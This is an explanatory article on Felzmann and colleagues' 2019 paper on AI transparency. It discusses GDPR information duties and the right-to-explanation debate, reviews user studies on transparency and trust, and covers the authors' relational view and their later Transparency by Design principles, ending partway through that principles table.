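# "Transparency you can trust": Felzmann and colleagues' 2019 article on AI transparency

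## The 2019 article and the data protection law it examined

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means openness about how a system works and how it reaches its results. Interest in it grew as banks, employers and public bodies began using software to make decisions about people, a practice called automated decision-making. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has required organisations to handle personal data transparently since May 2018.

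In June 2019 Heike Felzmann, Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, Christoph Lutz and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux published *Transparency you can trust*, an article in the journal Big Data & Society about what that duty requires of AI systems and whether meeting it achieves much. Felzmann worked at a bioethics centre in Galway, Fosch-Villaronga at a centre for law and digital technologies in Leiden, Lutz at an internet and society centre in Oslo, and Tamò-Larrieux at a centre for information technology and law in Zurich. They list their names alphabetically and state that they contributed equally. The article reports no new data and draws on legal commentary, philosophy and other people's experiments. Lutz's employer, BI Norwegian Business School, described it as a "conceptual paper" in its announcement, *New Article Published in Big Data & Society*. By May 2026 the citation database Scopus listed 323 citations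 of the article.

The article is loosely organised as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The thesis is the legal view that an organisation is transparent when it supplies information and explanations. The antithesis is a set of objections from social science, including user experiments with mixed results. Felzmann and colleagues then try to combine the two by treating transparency as communication, whose value to the user depends on whether the provider seems trustworthy.

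### The GDPR's rules, applied to a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to an online bank for a loan and software rejects her application without any employee looking at it. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the person whose data the bank uses, and the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use them. Felzmann and colleagues distinguish between prospective and retrospective transparency. Prospective transparency means informing her, before the bank processes any data, what data it will use and how its system works in general. Retrospective transparency means explaining afterwards how and why the system rejected her application.

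Article 5(1)(a) states the general principle, which covers both: controllers must process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Felzmann and colleagues call it a catch-all, which the applicant would invoke if no more specific rule fitted her case. They cite Article 84 for the steep fines for breaching it, but those fines are in Article 83(5), as Goodman and Flaxman (2016) note in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. Article 83(5) allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Article 84 leaves member states to set other penalties.

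Articles 12 to 14 are mainly prospective. Article 12 requires the bank to write concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. Article 13 lists what the bank must tell the applicant when it collects data from her, such as who it is and why it wants the data. Article 14 does the same for data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. If the bank makes decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. For example, the bank might state in a notice that software scores applicants, which kinds of data go into the score, and that a low score can lead to a refusal or a higher interest rate.

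Article 15 gives the applicant a right of access. It repeats the words about meaningful information, but she has to request that information and may do so at any time, including after the refusal. This makes the right hard to classify as either transparency before the decision or transparency after it.

Article 22(1) gives the applicant a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Article 22(2) permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), a bank that relies on contract or consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

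Recital 71 comments on Article 22 and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Its list of safeguards is almost the same as the one in Article 22(3), but it adds that the applicant should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. The applicant therefore cannot directly enforce the GDPR's plainest statement of retrospective transparency.

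### The dispute over a right to explanation, 2016 to 2018

Goodman and Flaxman, writing for computer scientists, claimed that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let people ask how an algorithm had reached a decision about them. They based this claim on the wording about meaningful information in Articles 13 and 14. They thought an explanation must at least relate inputs to predictions, so that people could ask whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant, or which features most affect its predictions.

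Their simulation shows why an applicant might want to know. They generated populations of 500 people, white and non-white, all with a 95% chance of repaying a loan. The algorithm lent only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for a person's chance of repaying was above 90%. White applicants always got credit, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, because there were too few of them for the algorithm to make a precise enough estimate. A notice listing the bank's data sources would not reveal this.

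The best-known rebuttal came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before deciding on the loan, the bank can normally describe only how its system works, but afterwards it could also tell the applicant her score, the data it considered in her case and the weight each item carried. Wachter and colleagues found no binding right in the GDPR to an explanation of a specific decision after it has been made.

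Wachter and colleagues examined the provisions in turn. Article 22(3) does not mention explanation, and the omission seems deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in what is now Article 22, but the Council of the EU then suggested putting it in a recital, and the final text did so. Articles 13 and 14 cannot supply the right, because the bank must give the information they require before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 was harder to rule out, since the applicant can use it after the refusal. They argued that its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They also pointed to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. It already gave people "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing, and member states had mostly limited this to how a system works in general. They concluded that the GDPR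 grants a limited "right to be informed".

The duty of transparency is older than the 2019 article suggests. Felzmann and colleagues trace it to a conference of privacy commissioners in Madrid in November 2009, but the 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already contained an openness principle, and the 1995 Directive obliged controllers to tell people who was processing their data and for what purpose. The Madrid conference may explain how the principle entered the GDPR's first draft in 2012.

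Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 contain a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". They disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Trained models are generally deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output), so a complete account of the bank's system, combined with the applicant's data, would also explain her refusal. This is correct, but neither side thinks that the GDPR requires a complete account. A bank could list every feature in its model, leave out the weights, and tell the applicant very little about why she failed. Selbst and Powles themselves thought such a list "not much of an explanation".

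So the disagreement is largely about the word "meaningful". Selbst and Powles proposed that information is meaningful if it allows a person to exercise her rights. The applicant must learn enough, for instance, to contest the refusal or to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want to prescribe a method of explanation, and warned that always requiring the principal factors might rule out neural networks that a bank could usefully explain in some other way.

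Wachter and colleagues have the stronger case on Article 22, and Selbst and Powles accept that a right to explanation cannot come from that article alone. The drafting history is weaker evidence about Article 15, because Parliament's failed amendment concerned a different provision.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to an explanation would help much even if it existed. Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by machine, while many of the systems behind well-known scandals advise a human. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but algorithmic harms often fall on groups. People also often want a decision undone more than explained. Mario Costeja González, who won a case against Google at the EU's Court of Justice in 2014, wanted a link to a long-repaid debt removed from searches for his name and apparently had no interest in why the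 algorithm ranked it so high. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy" and put more hope in impact assessments, certification, and outside bodies able to review a whole system. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), described Article 22 and Recital 71 together as a "strange mishmash of texts" that could not firmly mandate an explanation.

They accepted that an explanation may help a loan applicant overturn an automated refusal of credit. Her case is close to the strongest one for the right to an explanation, so conclusions drawn from it may not apply to other cases.

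Felzmann and colleagues report this dispute without formally taking a side, though they lean towards Selbst and Powles. They write that the wording of Articles 13 and 15 is very similar to the concept of an explanation, which people can obtain through Article 15. They leave open how detailed a "meaningful" explanation has to be, and the Court of Justice ruled on that question only in 2025. They suggest that a meticulous technical description is unlikely to serve the purpose, and that one should judge an explanation from the standpoint of the person who asks for it. It should let that person identify the main factors in the decision or see how certain factors would alter it. The bank might tell the applicant that her short employment history counted most against her, or that it would have approved a smaller loan. The second answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a different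 input would have changed the result.

This fits poorly with the article's opening pages, which define retrospective transparency as describing the processing "step by step" and making the system's internals open to inspection. An auditor may need that, but the applicant probably does not. Felzmann and colleagues never say which of the two standards the GDPR sets.

### Reasonable inferences

A decision can be bad even if the explanation for it is accurate. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her a loan because of what it inferred from her social media activity, she learns the reason but still doesn't get the loan. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) mentions a similar practice, in which third parties used Facebook data to decide who was eligible for loans.

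Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed a new right for such cases. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to verify and yet feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, the controller would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
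- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could afterwards challenge an inference that was unreasonable.

Felzmann and colleagues pair this proposal with the right to explanation because each supplies what the other lacks. The proposal would require the bank to justify its use of social media data before scoring anyone, and the right to explanation would require it to explain the individual refusal later. They argue that the two rights together would provide overall transparency, in line with the aim of Article 5(1)(a). This is a generous reading of existing law, because Wachter and Mittelstadt report that the Court of Justice had repeatedly confined data protection law to the data that go into a process. The Court had also denied, they report, that the law's purpose is to ensure accurate decisions or make decision-making fully transparent. Wachter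 and Mittelstadt presented the right they proposed as a reform that legislators would have to balance against trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business.

### Informed consent as the basis of the rules

Felzmann and colleagues find an ethical assumption beneath the information duties, that the user is an autonomous individual who weighs information against her own values and then decides. They note that postmodern, feminist and social constructionist thinkers reject this assumption because it ignores how history, society and relationships shape the self. But they think even someone who fully accepts the ideal of autonomy should object to the current practice of notice and consent, in which organisations publish a privacy statement and treat a ticked box as informed agreement.

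Informed consent, as ethicists understand it, requires much more. The provider must adapt the information to the person, avoid implicit coercion, explain concretely what the system does, and help the person understand and reflect before choosing. These conditions are hard to meet even when a trained professional explains the choice in person. A loan website with a long policy and a box to tick is unlikely to meet them, and on a voice assistant with no screen it may be difficult even to present the notice.

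This is a convincing criticism of online consent, which Edwards and Veale similarly call "debased currency", but it is too narrow an account of what the GDPR's information rules are for. Consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing in Article 6. The bank may also use the applicant's data because it needs them to enter into a contract with her, or because it has a legitimate interest in them. Edwards and Veale think it quite possible that companies collect as much data on these grounds as on consent. Articles 13 and 14 apply whichever ground the bank chooses, so it must tell her about the scoring even if it never asks for her agreement. In that case, the information has some purpose other than consent.

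The GDPR indicates what that purpose is. Recital 63, which Wachter and colleagues cite, says that people should have access to their data to "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness" of the processing. Article 22(3) gives the applicant a right to contest the refusal, which is difficult if she does not know why she was refused. Felzmann and colleagues include this use of transparency in a table adapted from the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, which lists "meaningful challenge" among the things transparency should enable for users, with credit approval as an example. But this use plays almost no part in their analysis of the ethics behind the law.

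The omission matters because their criticism applies more strongly to prospective notices than to retrospective explanations. Prospective notices reach people who mostly want to get on with the application. A person who has just been refused a loan has a specific decision to ask about and a motive to read the answer, though she still has to understand it and the bank has to answer honestly.

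## What user experiments say about transparency and trust, 2000 to 2026

### The eleven studies in the 2019 article

After discussing the law, Felzmann and colleagues review experiments on how people react when they can see something of how a system works. They tabulate eleven studies from 2000 to 2018, from research on how people interact with computers and robots. The systems include film, music and art recommenders, social robots, an essay-grading algorithm and Facebook's news feed. They judge the results mixed and conclude that, from a practical and user-centred perspective, "there is no clear use case for making intelligent systems more transparent". They argue that developers would bear the costs for uncertain benefits, and that people who demand transparency as a right have to address this.

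Sorting the studies by what they measured makes the results look less mixed. Only six list trust as an outcome. According to the article's summaries, Lim and Dey (2009) found that transparency raised trust in a system that recognises people's activities, and Chen and Sundar (2018) found the same for an eco-friendly mobile app. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that sound and complete explanations of a music recommender increased trust the most. For online advertisements, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) found that explanations worked best when they were neither too vague nor too specific. Of the other two studies, one found no significant gain in trust, and the other found that the effect depended on whether people got the result they expected.

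The other five studies measured outcomes such as satisfaction, acceptance and blame. Transparency could barely change whom people blame when they work with a robot and still make them happier with a music recommender. The table also leaves out sample sizes and effect sizes, so readers need the original papers to judge how strong the evidence for each result is.

### The art recommender

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust...*, tested a system that recommends works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam based on a person's ratings of other works. Volunteers used it to choose six artworks for a short presentation about their taste in art. Twenty-two saw recommendations without any explanation. Another 19 also had a "why" link, which opened a list of the properties, such as artist or theme, that the recommended work shared with works they had rated highly.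 A third group, also of 19, saw a percentage showing the system's confidence that they would find the work interesting.

People with the "why" link included more recommended works in their final six, a median of two compared with one. Their median score on a trust questionnaire, which ran from 1 to 7, was 4.7 compared with 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test statistics imply, roughly, that a random person with the link would accept more recommendations than a random person from the other group about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, and trust the system more about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence percentages had no significant effect on acceptance or trust.

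Felzmann and colleagues summarise this accurately, except that "no effect" on trust is too strong. With 41 people in the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. The positive result on acceptance also calls for some caution, because Cramer and colleagues excluded 22 of their 82 participants from the analysis, some of them for not using the "why" link they were given. The comparison is therefore partly between people curious enough to click the link and people in general.

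### The peer-graded essay

The article is less faithful to Kizilcec (2016), whose *How Much Information?* studied 103 learners in an online course. Each learner submitted an essay for other learners to mark, and software adjusted the marks for each marker's harshness and accuracy. The learners also marked their own essays, and Kizilcec used those marks to measure the grades they expected. He counted an expectation as violated if the learner's own mark was more than two points above the grade received.

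Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner one of three messages. The shortest gave the grade in a single sentence. The second also briefly explained the adjustment and its purpose. The longest added the original marks and showed how the software had changed them. Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

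| Message | Mean trust, expectation violated | Mean trust, expectation not violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust in the grading. But among those who read the shortest or the longest message, disappointed learners trusted the grading about one standard deviation less than the others did. There was no gap among those who read only about the procedure. Kizilcec suggests that disappointed people look for a justification and that a fair procedure can supply one. The individual marks may then confuse them or draw their attention back to the bad result.

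In their table, Felzmann and colleagues report only that high transparency leads to low trust when a system violates expectations. This is true, but disappointed learners who read almost nothing were nearly as distrustful as those who read the most. They also leave out the message that worked and Kizilcec's practical advice to give procedural information to people whose results surprise them.

Kizilcec's finding is not very secure either. The 103 learners were split into six groups, averaging about 17 people each. The gap closed from both sides: compared with the shortest message, the procedural message was associated with trust scores 0.70 higher among disappointed learners and 0.48 lower among the rest. He tested the gap for each message but reported no separate test of the disappointed learners' rise from 3.02 to 3.72. Still, of the eleven studies, this one is closest to the case of the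 refused loan applicant, because the learners' certificates depended on these grades and the disappointed learners had just received bad news.

### Facebook users who did not know about the algorithm

Telling people that an algorithm was used differs from explaining its decisions, and may have different effects. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that software had scored her without saying how. Felzmann and colleagues put studies of disclosure and studies of explanation in one table.

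In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) mainly studied disclosure. They interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 of them (62.5%) did not know that the news feed left out some of their friends' posts. They then showed each participant two columns, one with all their friends' posts and one with only those Facebook had displayed. Participants could also say which friends and posts they would have preferred to see. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17% of the posts.

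Many of those who had not known about the algorithm were surprised, and some were angry. Some had assumed that a friend whose posts they did not see had stopped using Facebook or did not feel close enough to share things with them, when the algorithm had hidden the posts. Correcting such mistakes is a benefit of disclosure, even if it does not make people more satisfied with Facebook. People seldom corrected them just by using the site, since those who knew about the algorithm had not been members for noticeably longer than those who did not.

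Felzmann and colleagues write that participants became more satisfied as the study went on. This fairly describes the interviews, in which more than half of the participants came to appreciate the filtering, but the follow-up does not show a lasting gain. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants replied to an email, and 24 of them said they were as satisfied as before the study or more so. Eslami and colleagues say that satisfaction stayed similar for most people. Six were less satisfied, and one participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt the company had lied to her. The study had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of any change came from the disclosure.

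Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment on the same news feed. They compared four kinds of explanation, which Felzmann and colleagues call what-, how-, why- and objective-explanations. All four made people more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations helped less with judging whether the output was correct or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently.

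The article reports the same pattern, using "accountability" for the judgements about bias and control, and adds that what- and how-explanations worked better than the other two. Under this pattern, a loan applicant might learn that the bank's software considers her employment history but still be unable to tell whether it assessed that history correctly.

### From "mixed results" to "no clear case"

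An average effect near zero can hide a benefit to some people, as it did in Kizilcec's experiment, so these studies do not justify concluding that there is no clear case for transparency. If the effect depends on what people learn and on whether the outcome disappointed them, studies that vary both should give mixed results. That is a reason to choose explanations carefully, and Felzmann and colleagues stress how much context matters.

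The eleven studies are also a poor guide to the decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making cover. Most concern entertainment, social media or other choices with little at stake, and Felzmann and colleagues do not describe how they searched for them. They acknowledge that most of the research took place in the United States, and suggest that transparency might do more good in European countries with high institutional trust, such as those of Northern Europe. The Amsterdam experiment does not clearly support this idea, but it is too small to be strong evidence against it. Felzmann and colleagues also found no reliable statistics on how often people ask large companies for access to their data or invoke Article 22, so they had little evidence from practice to compare with the experiments.

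A more basic problem is the use of trust as a measure of success. If the bank's software wrongly refuses many people who would repay, an explanation that makes applicants trust the software harms them. They would be better off if their trust matched the software's reliability. By that standard, an explanation succeeds when it lowers trust in unreliable software.

Kizilcec's results illustrate the difference. Average trust in his experiment was highest, at 4.18, among learners who got roughly the grade they expected and read the shortest message. That message was also the least accurate, because it described the grade as the one they had received from their peers, although software had adjusted it.

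Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people match their trust to a system's quality. Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) compared how good people thought the Rijksmuseum recommender was with how well it performed in a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender*. The two were related only among people who could see the reasons for its recommendations. An experiment that measured only average trust would miss this, because the average could stay the same while people the recommender served badly lowered their opinion of it and people it served well raised theirs.

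Asking people whether an explanation helped them is not a good substitute for testing what they understood. In the main art experiment, the researchers checked 21 participants' descriptions of how the system worked. Those with the "why" link gave more accurate descriptions, but how well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with how well they did understand it. Similarly, a bank that surveyed its applicants might learn that they felt well informed but very little about how much they understood.

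Two of the eleven studies measured how well people performed with the system, which is closer to what matters. According to the article's summaries, explanations made no difference to performance with a film recommender but improved it with the activity-recognition system. A better test would vary both the system's reliability and the explanation, and record whether people accept good results and reject bad ones.

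### Effects on behaviour

Transparency can also change what people do, and the concern about backfiring has more support here. After the Facebook study, 21 of the 30 people who replied had begun to manipulate what they saw, for instance by changing their settings or choosing more carefully which posts to "like". A few tried to get their own posts in front of more friends. This is fairly harmless in a news feed, and arguably users should have this kind of control. In a credit application, the same knowledge could help applicants improve their finances, but it could also help them decide which answers to falsify.

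Later research examines how people respond to transparency about algorithmic assessment. *From Opacity to Transparency*, on recruitment and performance evaluation, suggests that transparency may reduce job interviewees' stress but also encourage opportunism. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied transparency about algorithmic scores and the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies. They warn that isolated transparency measures can have considerable side effects, with consequences for automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and feedback loops. For example, an applicant who changes her behavior after learning that she has a low credit score may help make the prediction come true. These are reasons to consider what people will do with an explanation before requiring one, but they do not show that secrecy would serve applicants better.

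### Legal experts judge the explanations

Felzmann and colleagues also complained, citing Ausloos and colleagues (2018), that research on users had mostly ignored the law. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this gap in *The explanation dialogues* by asking legal experts to judge explanations against the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

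The case was a hypothetical bank whose software had refused a customer credit. State and colleagues trained a model on German credit data, which classified about 81.5% of test cases correctly, and generated explanations for the customer with standard software. There were four types:

- global SHAP, a chart of how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions on average;
- local SHAP, a chart of how much each feature contributed to this customer's result;
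- DICE, a table of changed versions of the customer's data that would have led to approval;
- LORE, a rule that accounts for the refusal, paired with a similar rule that would lead to approval.

Every expert saw the global chart and two of the other three, so only four people assessed LORE and six assessed DICE.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They liked the global chart least, because it contained nothing about the individual customer. Opinion was more divided on DICE, which gives the kind of counterfactual explanations that Felzmann and colleagues favour. A small majority thought it would let a customer contest the refusal, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination.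 DICE might have scored well in an ordinary user study.

State and colleagues could not say that any of the four complied with the GDPR. They found that the experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. This finding partly reflects the study's design, because State and colleagues assumed that the right to contest a decision requires some explanation of it. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it was one of the points in dispute between 2016 and 2018.

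Nine experts cannot settle what the law requires, and the study provides little evidence of how customers would react. The questionnaire asked the experts to answer as the bank's internal legal consultant, and they could only guess what an average customer would understand. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product", so explanations rewritten in plain language might be judged more favourably. The study brings the law into research on explanations, but it questioned lawyers instead of users. Neither this study nor the eleven in the 2019 article examined whether refused applicants who receive such explanations contest more of the wrong decisions and win.

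The experts judged explanations for refusals where the model had correctly classed the customer as high-risk and for refusals where it had made a mistake. Their answers hardly differed between the two. One expert commented that both cases needed the same information, because what mattered was how the model worked. This is a sensible standard for a legal right, since an applicant who asks for an explanation usually does not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

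## The relational view of transparency and the design principles that followed

### Audiences, selective disclosure and lock-in

Most of the experiments gave people an explanation and measured how they responded. In practice, a provider also decides whom to inform and what to leave out, and the people it informs may be unable to act on what they learn. After reviewing the experiments, Felzmann and colleagues draw on organisation studies and critical research on algorithms to discuss these problems.

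Felzmann and colleagues adapted a table from Weller that sets out what different audiences need from transparency. A developer wants to find and remove errors, while a user wants to know why the system reached a particular decision and to be able to challenge it. A regulator needs a detailed trail to audit, for example after a self-driving car crashes. The public wants to understand the system's strengths and limits. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, wants people to feel comfortable enough with its predictions to keep using it.

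The deployer's aim can conflict with the user's. A soothing explanation of a refused loan would serve the bank even if the refusal was a mistake. Felzmann and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, though it would have helped their later argument about trust. They instead criticize Weller for ignoring differences within each group. An Amazon Echo can pick up the voices of bystanders who never chose to use it, and people with disabilities often share assistive technology with carers and professionals who understand it better or worse than they do.

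Developers also differ in why they want transparency. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with early adopters who build systems from several cooperating language models. Some linked transparency to reproducing one another's work, others to audits or to winning users' trust. One developer's guess was that users benefit more from a high-level summary than from technical detail.

Tailoring information to each audience gives the provider more control over what each one sees. Felzmann and colleagues discuss the danger of selective disclosure using a distinction from the organisation scholars Albu and Flyverbom. On the first view, transparency as verifiability, an organisation is transparent when it discloses information that others can check. An example would be a shopping mall that announces at its entrance whether it tracks shoppers with facial recognition. On the second view,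 transparency as performativity, disclosure is a social act with motives and effects beyond the information conveyed. Albu and Flyverbom's example is Edward Snowden's disclosures about secret US surveillance. The public focused on the content, but other professionals had curated the material, and the people involved had strategic aims in releasing it.

Felzmann and colleagues use Google's privacy policy as an example. They found it highly specific, and in places very user-friendly, about what data Google collects, but extremely vague about what the data are for. It referred only in general terms to improving the user's experience. They write that this selective disclosure "seems designed to occlude" the scope of Google's data use.

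The policy does show a gap, but it cannot show what Google intended. For Google's intent, Felzmann and colleagues rely on Shoshana Zuboff's history of the large technology companies. Anyone who compares the policy with the GDPR's duty to state the purposes of processing will notice the gap without the idea of performativity. Performativity adds a guess about the effect on readers, who may take the detail about collection as a sign that the whole policy is open. That is plausible, but the article cites no test of it.

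Ananny and Crawford argue that a company can also hide what matters by disclosing too much. Google and Facebook let people download the data held about them, but Felzmann and colleagues note that the files can be too large and too badly formatted for an ordinary person to use. The GDPR seems to rule out such disclosures, though they think its wording leaves ample room for interpretation.

Later evidence from social media fits the concern about disclosures that nobody can check. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogues 210 notices, labels and controls that six large platforms show their users. These often make the platforms' decisions easier to understand, but they give users limited ways to verify or contest those decisions, especially where the platform ranks or recommends content. The study could not show whether the explanations were accurate.

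Even an honest and readable disclosure may be useless to someone who has no alternative. A person may get most of their devices and services from Google, Apple or Amazon, so that refusing one makes the others work less well. Switching is expensive, and few alternatives work with what the person already owns. A loan applicant has more choice because she can try another bank, unless the other banks use the same scores. Lock-in is a strong objection to notice and consent, which depends on the user being able to refuse, but a weaker one to transparency in general, since a journalist or regulator can still use information that the customer cannot.

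### From disclosure to trustworthiness

Felzmann and colleagues propose treating transparency as communication between provider and user. They start from the view that transparency is valuable only as a means to other things, such as trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill adds that giving someone information has value beyond the content, because the act can reassure the recipient that they are not being deceived or coerced. When the bank explains its refusal, the applicant learns about her application and about how the bank is prepared to treat her.

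She still has to decide whether to believe the bank. Philosophers such as Annette Baier describe trust as optimism about another's goodwill when we depend on them and they could exploit us. Such optimism can be misplaced, so responsible trust requires evidence that the other party deserves it. From this literature Felzmann and colleagues derive four criteria of trustworthiness, which in the bank's case might mean the following:

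- truthfulness: the bank gives its real reasons for refusing the loan;
- no exploitation of vulnerability: it does not use her urgent need for money to sell her a worse product;
- contribution to the benefits she expects: it assesses her competently, on relevant evidence;
- willingness to be held accountable: it answers her challenge and accepts correction.

A single explanation cannot establish any of these. Felzmann and colleagues follow Nancy Potter, who analyses trustworthiness as a virtue, and look for stable patterns of behaviour over time. They cite Zuboff's account of broken commitments and hidden exploitation by large technology companies as an example of a record that undermines a company's gestures of openness. On this view, an explanation from a bank with a good record gives more reason for trust than the same explanation from a bank with a bad one.

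The final step is democratic and legal accountability, which Felzmann and colleagues hold must come from outside the organisation because users have much less power than providers and cannot impose consequences on them. If the state enforces laws such as the GDPR effectively, citizens have some reason to believe what providers tell them. Without clear rules and enforcement, each user has to work out alone which providers are honest, and manipulation becomes easier.

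Felzmann and colleagues find support for their view that openness alone does not make AI trustworthy in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. Transparency is only one of the seven requirements in the guidelines. The others are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability.

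But the guidelines are about AI systems, while Baier's account is about parties capable of goodwill. Felzmann and colleagues move between the two, and also count technical safety and reliable operation as evidence of trustworthiness. Scoring software can be reliable even if the bank that owns it exploits its customers, so evidence about the software is not enough to answer the applicant's question about the bank.

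### Objections to the proposal

Published criticism that names the proposal is hard to find, but the argument is open to some objections. The most serious is that openness is easy to fake. A dishonest bank can publish the same friendly explanation as an honest one about as easily, so the explanation does not help the applicant tell them apart. Felzmann and colleagues write that people judge a provider's trustworthiness partly on its "apparent willingness" to be transparent. If so, a dishonest provider can also gain trust by appearing willing.

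Their emphasis on conduct over time is a partial answer. It works for companies that journalists and scholars have watched for years, but less well for a new lender, or for an applicant who deals with a bank once and cannot find out how it treated others. Users can sometimes build a record of conduct themselves. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, describe Turkopticon, which let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, share information about the people commissioning the work, especially those who behaved badly. Those workers dealt with commissioners repeatedly and had reason to share what they knew, unlike most people who have been refused a loan.

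External accountability is the better answer. If a regulator can inspect the bank's system and fine the bank for a false explanation, the bank has more reason to be truthful, and its explanation becomes better evidence of honesty. But the applicant is then relying mostly on the regulator's enforcement. Felzmann and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that the state's effectiveness will determine whether citizens can trust what providers disclose. The proposal is therefore more useful as an argument for enforcing transparency law than as a guide to judging a particular bank.

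The relational view also risks circularity. The applicant needs to know whether the bank is trustworthy before she can decide how much to rely on its information, but she needs information to judge whether it is trustworthy. She can avoid this circle by starting with something she can check. If the bank says it counted a missed payment against her, she can look at her own records. She can also consult sources the bank does not control. Both methods depend on verifiable information, so the relational view cannot replace transparency as verifiability.

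Finally, the article gives no measure of success. It calls for case studies of what makes transparency "meaningful and trustworthy in the users' eyes", but users can find a misleading explanation trustworthy. Researchers would need to know whether the trust was deserved, as with the experiments that measured average trust. A suitable test would show people disclosures from honest and dishonest providers and see whether they could tell the two apart.

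### Transparency by Design

The same four authors tried to make their ideas more practical in a sequel. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) begins with three perspectives from the public administration scholar Albert Meijer. Transparency as a virtue is an organisation's consistent openness about its conduct and intentions. Transparency as a relation holds between an organisation and a particular recipient, so it matters how the recipient receives and understands the information. Transparency as a system depends on the institutions around that relation, including the law and any bodies that can hold the organisation to account.

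Their example is content moderation, in which social media companies use software and human workers to remove posts that break the rules. Some companies publish reports with overall figures, which critics have called mostly performative, while a user whose post is removed may never learn why. From the perspective of virtue, the companies' professed moral motives do not always match their wider conduct. From the relational perspective, users need to know which post or passage broke which rule, and they have little reason to think complaining will change anything. The systemic perspective raises questions about bias, researchers' access to large numbers of individual decisions, and the outsourcing of distressing work to countries such as the Philippines, India and Mexico.

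The sequel uses "relational" more narrowly than the 2019 article, in which the value of a disclosure depended on the provider's trustworthiness. Relational transparency now mainly means fitting information to its recipient, and trust is one of several possible benefits. Felzmann and colleagues also concede that offering transparency may itself make users more loyal to an organisation, and so less inclined to leave for a less transparent system that would serve them better.

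The design framework has nine principles in three phases. It is modelled on Privacy by Design, a set of principles from the 1990s that later shaped Article 25 of the GDPR.

| Phase | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 1. Proactivity | Plan for transparency from the start |
| | 2. Integration | Document the data, processes and decisions, and state which inferences are acceptable |
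| | 3. Audience focus | Adapt information to users, regulators and the public |
| Information on data processing | 4. Data processing | Explain what data the system uses, how it uses them, and where humans intervene |
| | 5. Decision-making standards | Explain the criteria for decisions and justify them |
| | 6. Risk disclosure | State the risks, including bias, and the steps taken to reduce them |
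| Management of transparency | 7. Inspectability | Let auditors test the system on typical and unusual cases |
| | 8. Responsiveness | Answer queries individually, meaningfully and promptly |
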